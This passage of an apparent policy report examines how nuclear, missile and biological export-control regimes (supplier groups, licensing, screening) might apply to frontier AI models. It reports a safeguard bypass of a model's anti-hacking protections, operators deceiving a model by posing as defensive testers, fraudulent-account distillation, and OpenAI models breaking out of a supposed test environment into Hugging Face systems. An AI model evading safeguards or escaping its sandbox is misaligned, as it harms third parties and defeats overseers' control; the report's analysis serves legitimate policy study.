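Two statistical studies support that assumption. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) covers more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. It found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they also faced a military threat. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) looked only at sensitive help, such as weapon designs, fissile material or enrichment plants, and found that its recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear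 weapons. The weakness of both designs is that countries that secretly want a bomb have more reason to seek help. Both studies adjusted for threats, wealth and similar influences, but no study can fully adjust for secret intentions.

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp reviewed the history of national centrifuge programmes and found that small teams with ordinary engineering skills had repeatedly built working centrifuges with little or no foreign help. If he is right, refusing to sell centrifuge parts mainly stops countries with weak manufacturing skills.

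Jacques Hymans instead blames countries' failures to build nuclear weapons on political leaders who interfered with their scientists. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he reports that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects begun since 1970 failed and that the successful ones generally took far longer than expected. This slowdown roughly coincides with the growth of the supplier groups, but political interference alone could have produced much the same pattern.

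The best evidence on missiles comes from the country histories in Dinshaw Mistry's *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003). Export controls worked best when combined with American political pressure, as in Argentina, which gave up its Condor II missile in the early 1990s. They delayed but did not stop determined states with their own engineers, such as India.

Together, these studies make it likely that supplier groups delayed many state programmes and made them more expensive, but they do not give a reliable estimate of how long the delays were.

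These studies of supplier groups offer almost no evidence about nonstate actors, because they all analyse countries, and terrorist groups do not sign reactor agreements. A direct study would need records of refused orders that investigators later traced to would-be terrorists, and none of the supplier groups publishes such records. A reasonable indirect argument is that fewer state programmes leave terrorists fewer places to steal or buy from. But supplier groups do nothing about purchases within a single country, which is how Aum got most of its chemicals.

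### Outsiders, exceptions and vetoes

The oldest weakness of supplier regimes is that some suppliers never join. North Korea sold missiles and missile technology to Iran, Pakistan and Syria while members of the Missile Technology Control Regime were refusing to sell them. A. Q. Khan sold centrifuges from Pakistan, which was not in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Some countries outside these groups promise to follow the rules anyway. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017), China agreed to adhere to the missile guidelines in 1992, and the United States has used sanctions against it over missile exports. China applied for full membership in 2004, but the members did not admit it. The Australia Group (2026) announced in June that Albania and Montenegro had declared adherence to its rules in 2025, the first countries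 to do so since Kazakhstan ten years earlier. Such promises are easy to make, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group says that nobody in it verifies them.

Members also weaken the rules by reinterpreting them. In July 2020 the United States reinterpreted the missile guidelines so that exports of large drones flying slower than 800 kilometres per hour no longer faced a strong presumption of refusal. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the change was partly meant to increase sales.

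The exception for India did more damage to the principle of common rules. Governments founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group because India had carried out a nuclear test in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1992 the members agreed to supply a country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state only if the International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect all its nuclear activities. India never accepted that condition. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying and resistance from Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, the group let its members sell to India's civilian sites anyway. In return India agreed to separate those sites from its military ones, open them to inspectors, tighten its export controls and continue its moratorium on testing.

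The exception for India probably did little to help terrorists. India had a fairly good record of not passing nuclear technology on, and the deal brought inspectors into more of its reactors. But other buyers learned from it that a sufficiently important customer can wait for the rules to change. China later sold Pakistan two more power reactors and defended the sale as part of an older contract. India and Pakistan have since applied to join the group, and the members have turned both down because neither belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

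Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the consensus rule has become the main problem. Russia and Ukraine both belong to Wassenaar, so every change to its lists needs the consent of both. The peace research institute SIPRI reports that a Russian veto has blocked several additions. The members could still agree only on modest changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance.

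Like-minded countries have responded by controlling the blocked items under their own laws. In September 2024 the United States controlled exports of quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, and exempted exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The European Union added many of the same items to its common list in 2025. This is quicker than waiting for Moscow to agree, and the exemption gives other governments a commercial reason to copy the list. But countries outside the group can still sell the goods, and they are likely to regard the group as an economic bloc. SIPRI warns that governments increasingly use export controls as "offensive economic tools", at the expense of nonproliferation.

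Russia is only part of the explanation for the deadlock. The Australia Group has never included Russia, and it does agree on list changes more reliably than the other groups. Yet Brockmann found that it had carried out no major reform in ten years, even though biotechnology had spread to many more countries. He also mentions that the groups meet at most twice a year and get little attention from senior politicians, and removing one hostile member would not fix either problem.

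### The arithmetic of the weakest supplier

Suppose a buyer approaches 20 suppliers, and each independently refuses with probability 0.95. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the buyer succeeds nearly two times in three. For a 90% chance that all 20 refuse, each supplier would have to refuse 99.5% of the time.

Refusal notices improve these odds because suppliers no longer decide independently. If the first supplier refuses with probability 0.95 and the other 19, once warned, each refuse with probability 0.99, the chance that all 20 refuse rises to 0.95 × 0.99^19, or 78%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a duty to consult can be worth having even though it forbids nothing. The improvement disappears if the buyer returns under another name.

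Adding one supplier outside the group that refuses only half the time cuts the chance that every supplier refuses from 78% to 39%. If the outsider sells to anyone, the chance falls to zero, and the other 20 suppliers have given up business without stopping the buyer. American export rules call this problem foreign availability, which exists when a buyer can in fact get an item of comparable quality from a foreign source, in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective.

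These calculations assume that a single sale is enough. That is true of anything the buyer can copy, but often false for hardware. A centrifuge programme needs thousands of parts, and one that manages to buy a batch may wait years for the next.

### Few suppliers, but one release is enough

Frontier AI models seem well suited to a supplier group because a few companies in the United States and China make all of them. Production of the hardware behind them is even more concentrated. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each dual-use good on the nuclear list had between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain had only one to three. If each supplier independently has a 95% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse is 77% with five suppliers, compared with 36% with 20.

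There are two problems with this approach, and the first is that developers can publish a model's weights. A company that sells a missile part to the wrong customer can stop selling, but a developer that publishes weights supplies everyone at once, including the buyers its competitors turned away. After that, no one can deny access to the model.

The number of suppliers also grows as training gets cheaper and companies further from the frontier reach the same ability. Each new supplier adds another chance of a release. If three developers have the ability and each independently holds back with probability 0.95, the chance that none releases it is 86%. With 20 developers, the chance falls to 36%. A supplier group for AI would therefore be strongest just after a dangerous ability appears.

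Developers have already made opposite decisions about releasing the weights of models with similar general ability. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and kept the weights private. In May of that year the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 model, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so the scores don't prove that R1 was as dangerous. But no procedure required either company, or either government, to raise the question with the other.

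### Kimi K3 and the lag behind closed models

Testers can measure whether published models are of "comparable quality". In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI released its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with the best closed American models and with GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open-weight model at hacking a month earlier.

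| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Well above both |
| Browser flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, such as making the browser crash, so Kimi K3 scored 32% without fully exploiting any flaw. The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, and the testers concluded from this that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

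Real networks would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders and contained a deliberate route through it. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The American models are stronger, but because their public versions often refuse to help with attacks, their advantage for a criminal is smaller than the table suggests.

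TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. The licence can restrain companies that want to stay on good terms with Moonshot, but thieves will ignore it.

AISI has also estimated how many months open models are behind closed ones, by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between the two releases. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro were mostly 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models from the first nine months of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on short hacking tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on the network attack, where V4-Pro did worse.

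Kimi K3 is newer than both and fits the same range. In AISI's tests that spring, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, reached step 16 of the network attack on average. Kimi K3 reached step 17 in July, about five months after that release. It had not matched the next jump, in April 2026, when AISI recorded some of its largest ever gains from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures how soon open models would repeat those gains.

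Özcan and colleagues cite a wider estimate, a 2024 finding by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. AISI states that its own estimate covers only cyberattacks, so it doesn't show how long the lag is in biology.

Availability also depends on price. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with the two closed Claude models in AISI's comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone who can run a worse model 70 times for the price of one attempt with a better one may not mind that it usually fails, at least against targets that don't notice the failures.

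### What publication is good for

A supplier group that discouraged publishing model weights would also deprive many honest users of the benefits of open models. People who run an open model on their own machines do not have to send their data to a foreign company. They can adapt the model, and no provider can change or withdraw it. AISI itself uses open weights for some of its safety research.

Having a model that can't be withdrawn became much more valuable in June 2026, when the US government began requiring Anthropic to have a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Open-weight models give such countries some protection against decisions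 made in Washington or Beijing.

Defenders use open models too. In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, the site that hosts most published models. The OpenAI models were running with reduced safeguards in what the company thought was an isolated test environment. Open-weight models helped Hugging Face fend them off, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

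The economic benefits of open-weight models are plausible but hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the software platform GitHub in 2024, about twice as many as the year before, but concede that there are few studies of these benefits.

They propose tiered release as a way to keep most of these benefits. A developer would test a model against specific threats before release, and the results would decide how open it could be:

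- Most models would remain free to download.
- A model above a danger threshold but with clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers, much as biomedical databases such as UK Biobank give out sensitive records.
- Other users could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they never receive the weights.
- Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these.

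Of the two middle tiers, the sandbox is sounder than letting verified researchers download the weights, because each downloaded copy could leak. Meta tried something close to this download tier in February 2023, when it gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Somebody posted the weights on an internet forum about a week later. A sandbox avoids that risk, but it is a form of hosted access, so researchers still depend on the provider.

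Technical safeguards might one day make the choice less stark. Researchers are developing models that resist retraining and ways to remove dangerous knowledge before release. Özcan and colleagues consider these methods promising but immature, and a supplier group would be unwise to rely on them yet.

Countries also need common standards for assigning models to tiers. If one country's testers put a model in the top tier and a company in another country publishes an equally capable model a month later, the first model's developer loses customers and the restrictions on it make nobody safer.

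### What an AI supplier group could achieve

A group could not prevent publication forever, but it might delay it. The length of the delay would depend on how much the best-funded developer outside the group could spend. An outsider that can spend a tenth of what it first costs to develop a dangerous ability would catch up in about two years if the cost falls threefold a year, and in one year if it falls tenfold. The delay would be shorter if the outsider could train on answers from the members' models.

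One to two years would be a real improvement on 4 to 7 months. It is long enough for most organisations to patch their software, and for the strongest models to find many of the flaws first. Hospitals and power companies with old equipment would still be exposed afterwards. This assumes that the outsider has a tenth of the money or less, which today requires every leading Chinese developer to be in the group. Without them, the group would do little except handicap American and European companies that publish.

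The no-undercut rule would have to change because it ties each refusal to a buyer, and a public download has no named buyer. An AI group could tie refusals to a model's abilities instead. If one member held back a model because it passed an agreed test, for example by completing a simulated network attack in most attempts, the other members would have to consult before allowing the publication of any model that passed the same test. Cheating would be easy to detect because the release would be public, but the weights could not be recalled, so each government would need the legal power to stop a release beforehand. China's draft export controls may give its government that power, but the United States has no equivalent rule for published weights.

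Governments would also have to be the members, because competing companies that agree among themselves to withhold a product may break antitrust law.

Chinese developers have little reason to join a supplier group on the terms of the existing ones. By publishing their model weights, companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek win users abroad who would hesitate to send data to China. They also probably have fewer chips than their American competitors for serving the world directly. A ban on open weights would hurt them far more than OpenAI or Anthropic. The Chinese government has also objected for years to groups of exporters that set rules for everyone else, and members of the Missile Technology Control Regime did not answer its application to join.

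The Nuclear Suppliers Group offers better precedents. The Soviet Union was one of the seven countries at its first meetings in 1975, even though it was the main rival of the United States, because neither country wanted more nuclear powers. China joined in 2004, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010) that China attaches great importance to the group. Both cases suggest that a rival will help run a supplier group if the rival has a full vote and the group's purpose is narrow.

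An offer that China could plausibly accept would make it a founding member with an equal say over the tests. It would restrict only open models with a few specific abilities, mainly in hacking and biology. It would delay their publication rather than forbid it, perhaps until twelve months after the first closed model with the same ability. It would also require American companies to make a significant concession, such as giving security teams in other member countries early access to their strongest models, so that Chinese banks and hospitals could use the delay to repair their systems. China would probably ask for looser chip controls too. The United States is unlikely to agree, since those controls serve a different purpose, so a group that depended on loosening them would probably never start.

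An AI regime should copy only part of the consensus rule. Members could agree unanimously on the list of abilities once, and then let a technical panel update the tests by majority vote. Otherwise any member could block updates to the AI list, as Russia has done with Wassenaar's.

A supplier group for unreleased weights is workable under existing rules. There are few suppliers, each transfer has a named recipient, and other suppliers could act on a refusal notice. The gain would be modest, because developers seldom give their best weights to outsiders anyway.

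A group of suppliers could at most delay the publication of advanced models' weights, and only if China joined. This is still worth trying while so few companies can build frontier models, because each additional company that can do so makes agreement harder and a leak more likely.

For hosted access, the group could alert other providers when one cuts off a customer for misuse. The alerts would have to arrive within minutes, because the customer could open an account elsewhere that quickly. This could work among the handful of companies that offer closed frontier models, but it would fail for open-weight models. Any cloud company can host those, so there would again be far too many suppliers for all of them to refuse.

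## Licensing and screening users

A supplier has to recognise dangerous customers before it can turn them away. In the weapons regimes, most of this screening happens when a company applies for an export licence.

### How a licence application works

Suppose a vaccine maker abroad orders a 50-litre fermenter from an American company. The company first classifies the machine by comparing it with the control list. Sealed fermenters of 20 litres or more are on the list, so the company needs a licence unless the buyer's country belongs to the Australia Group.

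The buyer then signs an end-user statement, listing the fermenter's address, purpose and users, and promising not to pass the machine on without permission. A dishonest buyer will lie, but officials can check a written statement, and a lie in it is easier to prosecute than a bad intention.

The exporter also compares the names of the buyer, the bank and the freight company with government lists of restricted people and firms. Software does most of this and flags similar spellings, so an employee has to clear many innocent matches. The check misses front companies founded too recently to be on any list.

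The US Commerce Department passes export license applications to the Defense, State and Energy departments, which may have intelligence about the buyer that the exporter lacks. Together, the four departments can approve the sale, refuse it, or attach conditions, such as requiring the buyer to keep a fermenter in one building and admit inspectors.

After a fermenter is shipped to a vaccine maker, an American official may visit to check that it is where it should be. The Commerce Department handles tens of thousands of applications a year but makes only one or two thousand such checks, so most buyers are never visited. Since October 2022, it has made further sales harder if the buyer's government blocks a visit for more than 60 days.

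### Fake customers

Licensing officials know how many applications they refuse, but not how many they wrongly approve. Covert tests can reveal these errors because the testers know the applicant is fake. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has run several such tests.

In 2007 GAO used two fake companies to apply for licences to hold radioactive sources that could be used in a dirty bomb. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent one company a licence within 28 days, without meeting anyone from it. Two suppliers then agreed to sell that company dozens of industrial gauges, far more than the licence allowed. GAO sent the other application to a state regulator, but withdrew it when officials said they would visit the premises.

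GAO tried again in 2016 with three invented companies. Only one got a licence, because officials looked more closely at the other two. Two sellers then offered that company material that, combined, would have reached a more dangerous category. In 2022 GAO tested sellers instead of regulators, to see whether they would notice that a buyer had no valid licence. Neither of the two sellers noticed, and both shipped the material, though GAO refused the deliveries. Sellers had to confirm licences with a regulator only for larger quantities.

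The 2009 test concerned military and dual-use goods. GAO posed as an ordinary company and bought night-vision equipment, motion sensors of a type used in guided missiles, and spark gaps, a medical component that can also trigger a nuclear weapon. The sellers needed no export licence because the buyer was in the United States. GAO then mailed harmless imitations of several items abroad, and nobody stopped them. Licensing officials cannot screen a buyer who purchases goods domestically and sends them abroad without applying for a licence.

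The largest test involved DNA. In 2023 Rey Edison, Kevin Esvelt and a colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped them. This implies, at 95% confidence, that between 1% and 18% of similar suppliers would have stopped the order. The suppliers broke no law, since the fragments were harmless alone and American rules covered only the assembled virus. The orders also came from a real biosecurity organisation, although it did no laboratory work. A supplier might reasonably have trusted this customer, but most did not notice any reason to ask questions.

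Across these tests, officials who visited or questioned applicants did better than those who relied on paperwork. But GAO made very few attempts, and one licence in three tries is consistent with a true success rate from 1% to 91%. Covert tests also don't measure how many people screening deters from trying. The testers had nothing to fear from being caught, whereas fear of a paper trail kept Aum Shinrikyo from ordering bacteria.

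### Why screening scales badly

Even a very accurate check can flag mostly innocent users when malicious users are rare. If p is the share of users who are malicious, d the share of malicious users the check detects, and f the share of innocent users it flags by mistake, the probability that a flagged user is malicious is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)). The table uses invented numbers of users, with d at 99% and f at 1% in both columns.

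| | Open service | Licensed customers |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Malicious users | 100 | 10 |
| Malicious users flagged | 99 | About 10 |
| Innocent users flagged | About 100,000 | About 20 |
| Chance that a flagged user is malicious | 0.1% | 33% |

An investigator can look into 30 licensed customers in a few weeks. On the open service, only about one flag in a thousand is correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001% for half the flags to be correct.

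A second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, would leave about 1,000 innocent users and 98 malicious ones flagged. A third would leave 10 and 97. In practice the checks are rarely independent. A security researcher whose questions a computer program flags may also alarm a human reviewer, and a cover story that gets past one may get past the other.

The problem is worse for online services because users make many requests and banned users can come back under another name. If a provider checks every request and 1% of harmless ones are flagged, 63% of innocent users will have had at least one false alarm after a hundred requests. If each new account has a 1% chance of escaping detection, someone who opens 69 accounts has an even chance of getting at least one through. An exporter's customer would need a new company, address and business history for each attempt.

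The harm from false alarms depends on how the provider responds to them. Giving 100,000 innocent users a more cautious answer to one question might be tolerable, even though closing their accounts would not be.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government tried to apply export licensing to a very widely used service. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software and networks.

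Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. The government learned of their report and responded with a letter from the Commerce Department, which Anthropic received at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreign persons inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

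Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it objected to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow bypass.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

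*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later reported that every other model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order failed the test of foreign availability, because an attacker could get the same help from a model the order did not cover.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that his second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos. The more dangerous version therefore returned first, for vetted users, while the safer public version remained unavailable.

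On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which it reported blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing and quick notice of serious bypasses.

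The order did lead to a better safeguard, but it was poorly targeted for denying a capability to nonstate actors. If Anthropic had managed to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could lawfully have kept access, while a French hospital's security team would have lost it. Nationality is easy to write into a rule, but it is a very weak indicator of whether someone wants to break into a power company.

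### Is access to a model an export?

The Commerce Department had sent such "is-informed" letters before, for example to the chip company Nvidia, but never to restrict the use of an AI model. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that export controls assume an item moves from one jurisdiction to another. When people use a hosted model from abroad, only their questions and the model's answers cross the border.

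The department cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other requires a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials some factual basis for worrying about those services, but finds no precedent for using that risk to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

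Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might control. Model weights fit the law best, but ordinary users never receive them, so a rule about weights would mainly affect foreign staff, including some of those needed to repair the safeguards. Dangerous answers might also count as controlled technology if they contain the information needed to build a listed hacking tool. The third possibility, controlling all use of the model, has the weakest legal support.

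The department's record weakens its position on this last point. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of software was a service rather than an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

The best argument for treating access to a model as a transfer may be distillation, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Access would then be a transfer if enough answers amount to a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that customers run, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude that version. The comparison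 is persuasive for a person who asks a few hundred questions, but less so for an organisation that asks millions to build a competitor.

A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the order a week later. If officials want a lasting licence requirement for hosted access, they would be wise to ask Congress for one. As a smaller improvement, Mayer Brown suggests publishing a temporary control list entry with technical thresholds, so that every developer knows in advance which models are affected. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block a model after an outside assessment, with protections against political favouritism.

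### How allies reacted

The European Union negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, then lost it days after Anthropic made an offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency was among those cut off. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that European officials then had to bargain with the White House instead of the company.

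Some politicians took the order as a hostile act. The Edge Singapore quotes Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, who said the order showed that Washington saw Europe "as an enemy, not as a friend and ally". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that relying heavily on certain models leaves a country vulnerable. The European Commission accepted that the security concern was real but asked for a solution that did not discriminate against partners.

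At their summit that month, the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models, the Grenada Chronicle reports. It would resemble the exemptions that members of supplier groups often give one another. The dispute continued after the order ended. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models.

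Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the embargo undermined Washington's own campaign to sell American AI abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, mention a Japanese rival already marketed as free of export-control risk. Neither article measures how many customers left. If many do leave for open-weight models, restrictions meant to deny access would make denial harder, because nobody can screen the users of those models.

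### Vetted access and account checks

AI companies had begun their own form of licensing before June. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required some organisations that use its API to verify themselves with a government ID before they can use certain advanced models. Each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a new verified identity is harder to get than a new email address. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by entities in places it does not serve, such as China.

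The stricter programmes are for security work. Since February 2026, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme has let individuals verify their identity, and companies apply for their teams, to get fewer refusals on legitimate tasks. Anthropic selects each organisation in its Glasswing programme individually. In late June, OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and gave officials the partners' names.

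Vetting by a company has the same weakness as an end-user statement. *From PGP to Mythos* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports that American officials were alarmed by the suspected Chinese ties of a South Korean company that had passed the vetting for Mythos. The company denies the ties. Officials may have had intelligence that Anthropic lacked, or they may have been wrong. Either way, it would have been better for Anthropic and the officials to share what they knew before access was granted.

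Providers screen ordinary users mostly by monitoring their requests. Fable's classifiers block clearly harmful requests and many ambiguous ones. Anthropic also deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably innocent, so that a user who slightly misleads the classifier still can't get dangerous help. It made this safety margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model, and the new classifier introduced in June increased false alarms during routine programming.

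The user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. This is sensible given how many false alarms screening produces, because a programmer with an innocent question gets a slightly worse answer but keeps the account. Switching models protects less well if the older model can also help an attacker.

Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days to look for patterns across requests. It admits that this policy is a real drawback for customers, some of whom do not want their data stored. Checking nationality would require still more personal information. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy after the June order so that it could collect citizenship data. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they needed to assess their users' nationality. Such records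 attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers might have got images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor.

### What got past the checks

Monitoring catches serious misuse, but often after it has begun. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts. In the Chinese espionage campaign it detected the following month, the operators convinced the model they were doing defensive security testing, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Real defenders make the same requests for honest reasons, and the model could not check the operators' claim with an employer.

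Distillation is harder to spot by looking at one account at a time. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach. Anthropic had to link the accounts through shared payment details, timing and similar questions. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders cannot inspect its account records, but the scale shows that banning one customer achieves little when false identities are easy to create.

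Distillation matters for nonstate actors even though few of them could do it themselves. If a company trains a model on the answers of a restricted model and then publishes the weights, anyone can download part of what the original provider was trying to withhold. The imitation will lack some of the original's abilities and may lack its safeguards.

A provider can slow distillation by limiting each verified organisation's queries, hiding the model's intermediate reasoning and comparing traffic with other providers. Chan proposes that the United States and China share information about people who try to misuse models, including examples of their requests. The United States is unlikely to share its methods for detecting distillation with China, whose companies are accused of it. Sharing warnings about a criminal gang that attacks hospitals in both countries would be easier.

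### What to borrow for hosted access

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) notes that a provider can monitor, limit or revoke access after granting it. The check after shipment can therefore become the strongest step in licensing instead of the weakest, and the provider does not need to send anyone abroad to do it.

Licences should be required for access to a dangerous ability, rather than for any use of a general service. Licensing every user would overwhelm any government with hundreds of millions of applications, nearly all from people who want help with homework or spreadsheets. If only the dangerous ability were restricted, most people could use the model freely with that ability blocked, and an organisation that needed the ability for legitimate work would apply for access.

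For a few thousand applicants, the older procedures make sense. An applicant would state who will use the model and for what purpose, and the provider would confirm this through a contact it had found independently. Governments could check applicants' names against intelligence that companies never see. Conditions of access might require a security firm to test only systems whose owners have agreed and to keep records that the provider can inspect. Access would expire unless the firm renewed it.

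Such a programme should admit more than just large companies. Chatham House observes that the first organisations to get Mythos back in June were all American. Small hospitals and the volunteers who maintain widely used software also need to find flaws before attackers do, and they have fewer staff to fill in forms. A provider could reach many of them through a national security agency that vouches for them, or scan their software without giving them the unrestricted model.

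Governments should also test these programmes as GAO tested the nuclear regulator, by sending in fake applicants and publishing the results. Without such tests, a company's count of closed accounts doesn't show how many it should have closed. An auditor would need hundreds of attempts across several providers to estimate the failure rate with any precision, but testing online services that many times is affordable.

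Licensing works even better for unreleased weights than for hosted access, as long as only a handful of organisations receive a copy. Officials can visit each organisation and inspect its security before the transfer. Inspecting afterwards is less useful than it is for a fermenter, because someone can copy the file and leave the original in place. Neither licensing nor inspection helps with published weights, because there is no customer to screen.

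## Protecting materials and model weights from theft

Licensing covers only transfers that the holder agrees to make, so anyone who keeps fissile material or unreleased model weights also has to protect them from theft.

### How a nuclear site guards its material

The operator first has to know how much material it has. Metal parts in sealed containers are easy to count, but a plant that handles powders and liquids has to measure them and draw up a balance for each period:

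unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference is rarely zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material stays in the pipes. Suppose a plant processes 1,000 kilograms a year and the standard error of the whole balance is 0.3% of that. Even without a theft, the books will typically be off by about 3 kilograms, and by more than 6 kilograms about one year in twenty. A theft of 2 kilograms would be hard to tell apart from ordinary error. More frequent balances and radiation detectors at the exits help.

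The operator also checks employees' backgrounds, admits only people who need to be near the material, and often requires them to work in pairs.

Fences, doors and vaults can only slow intruders down, so guards must arrive before the intruders finish. If the barriers delay intruders for 12 minutes after the first alarm, and the guards need 2 minutes to confirm the alarm and 7 to arrive, they have 3 minutes to spare. If the first alarm sounds only when somebody opens the vault, the delay from the outer barriers gives the guards no extra time.

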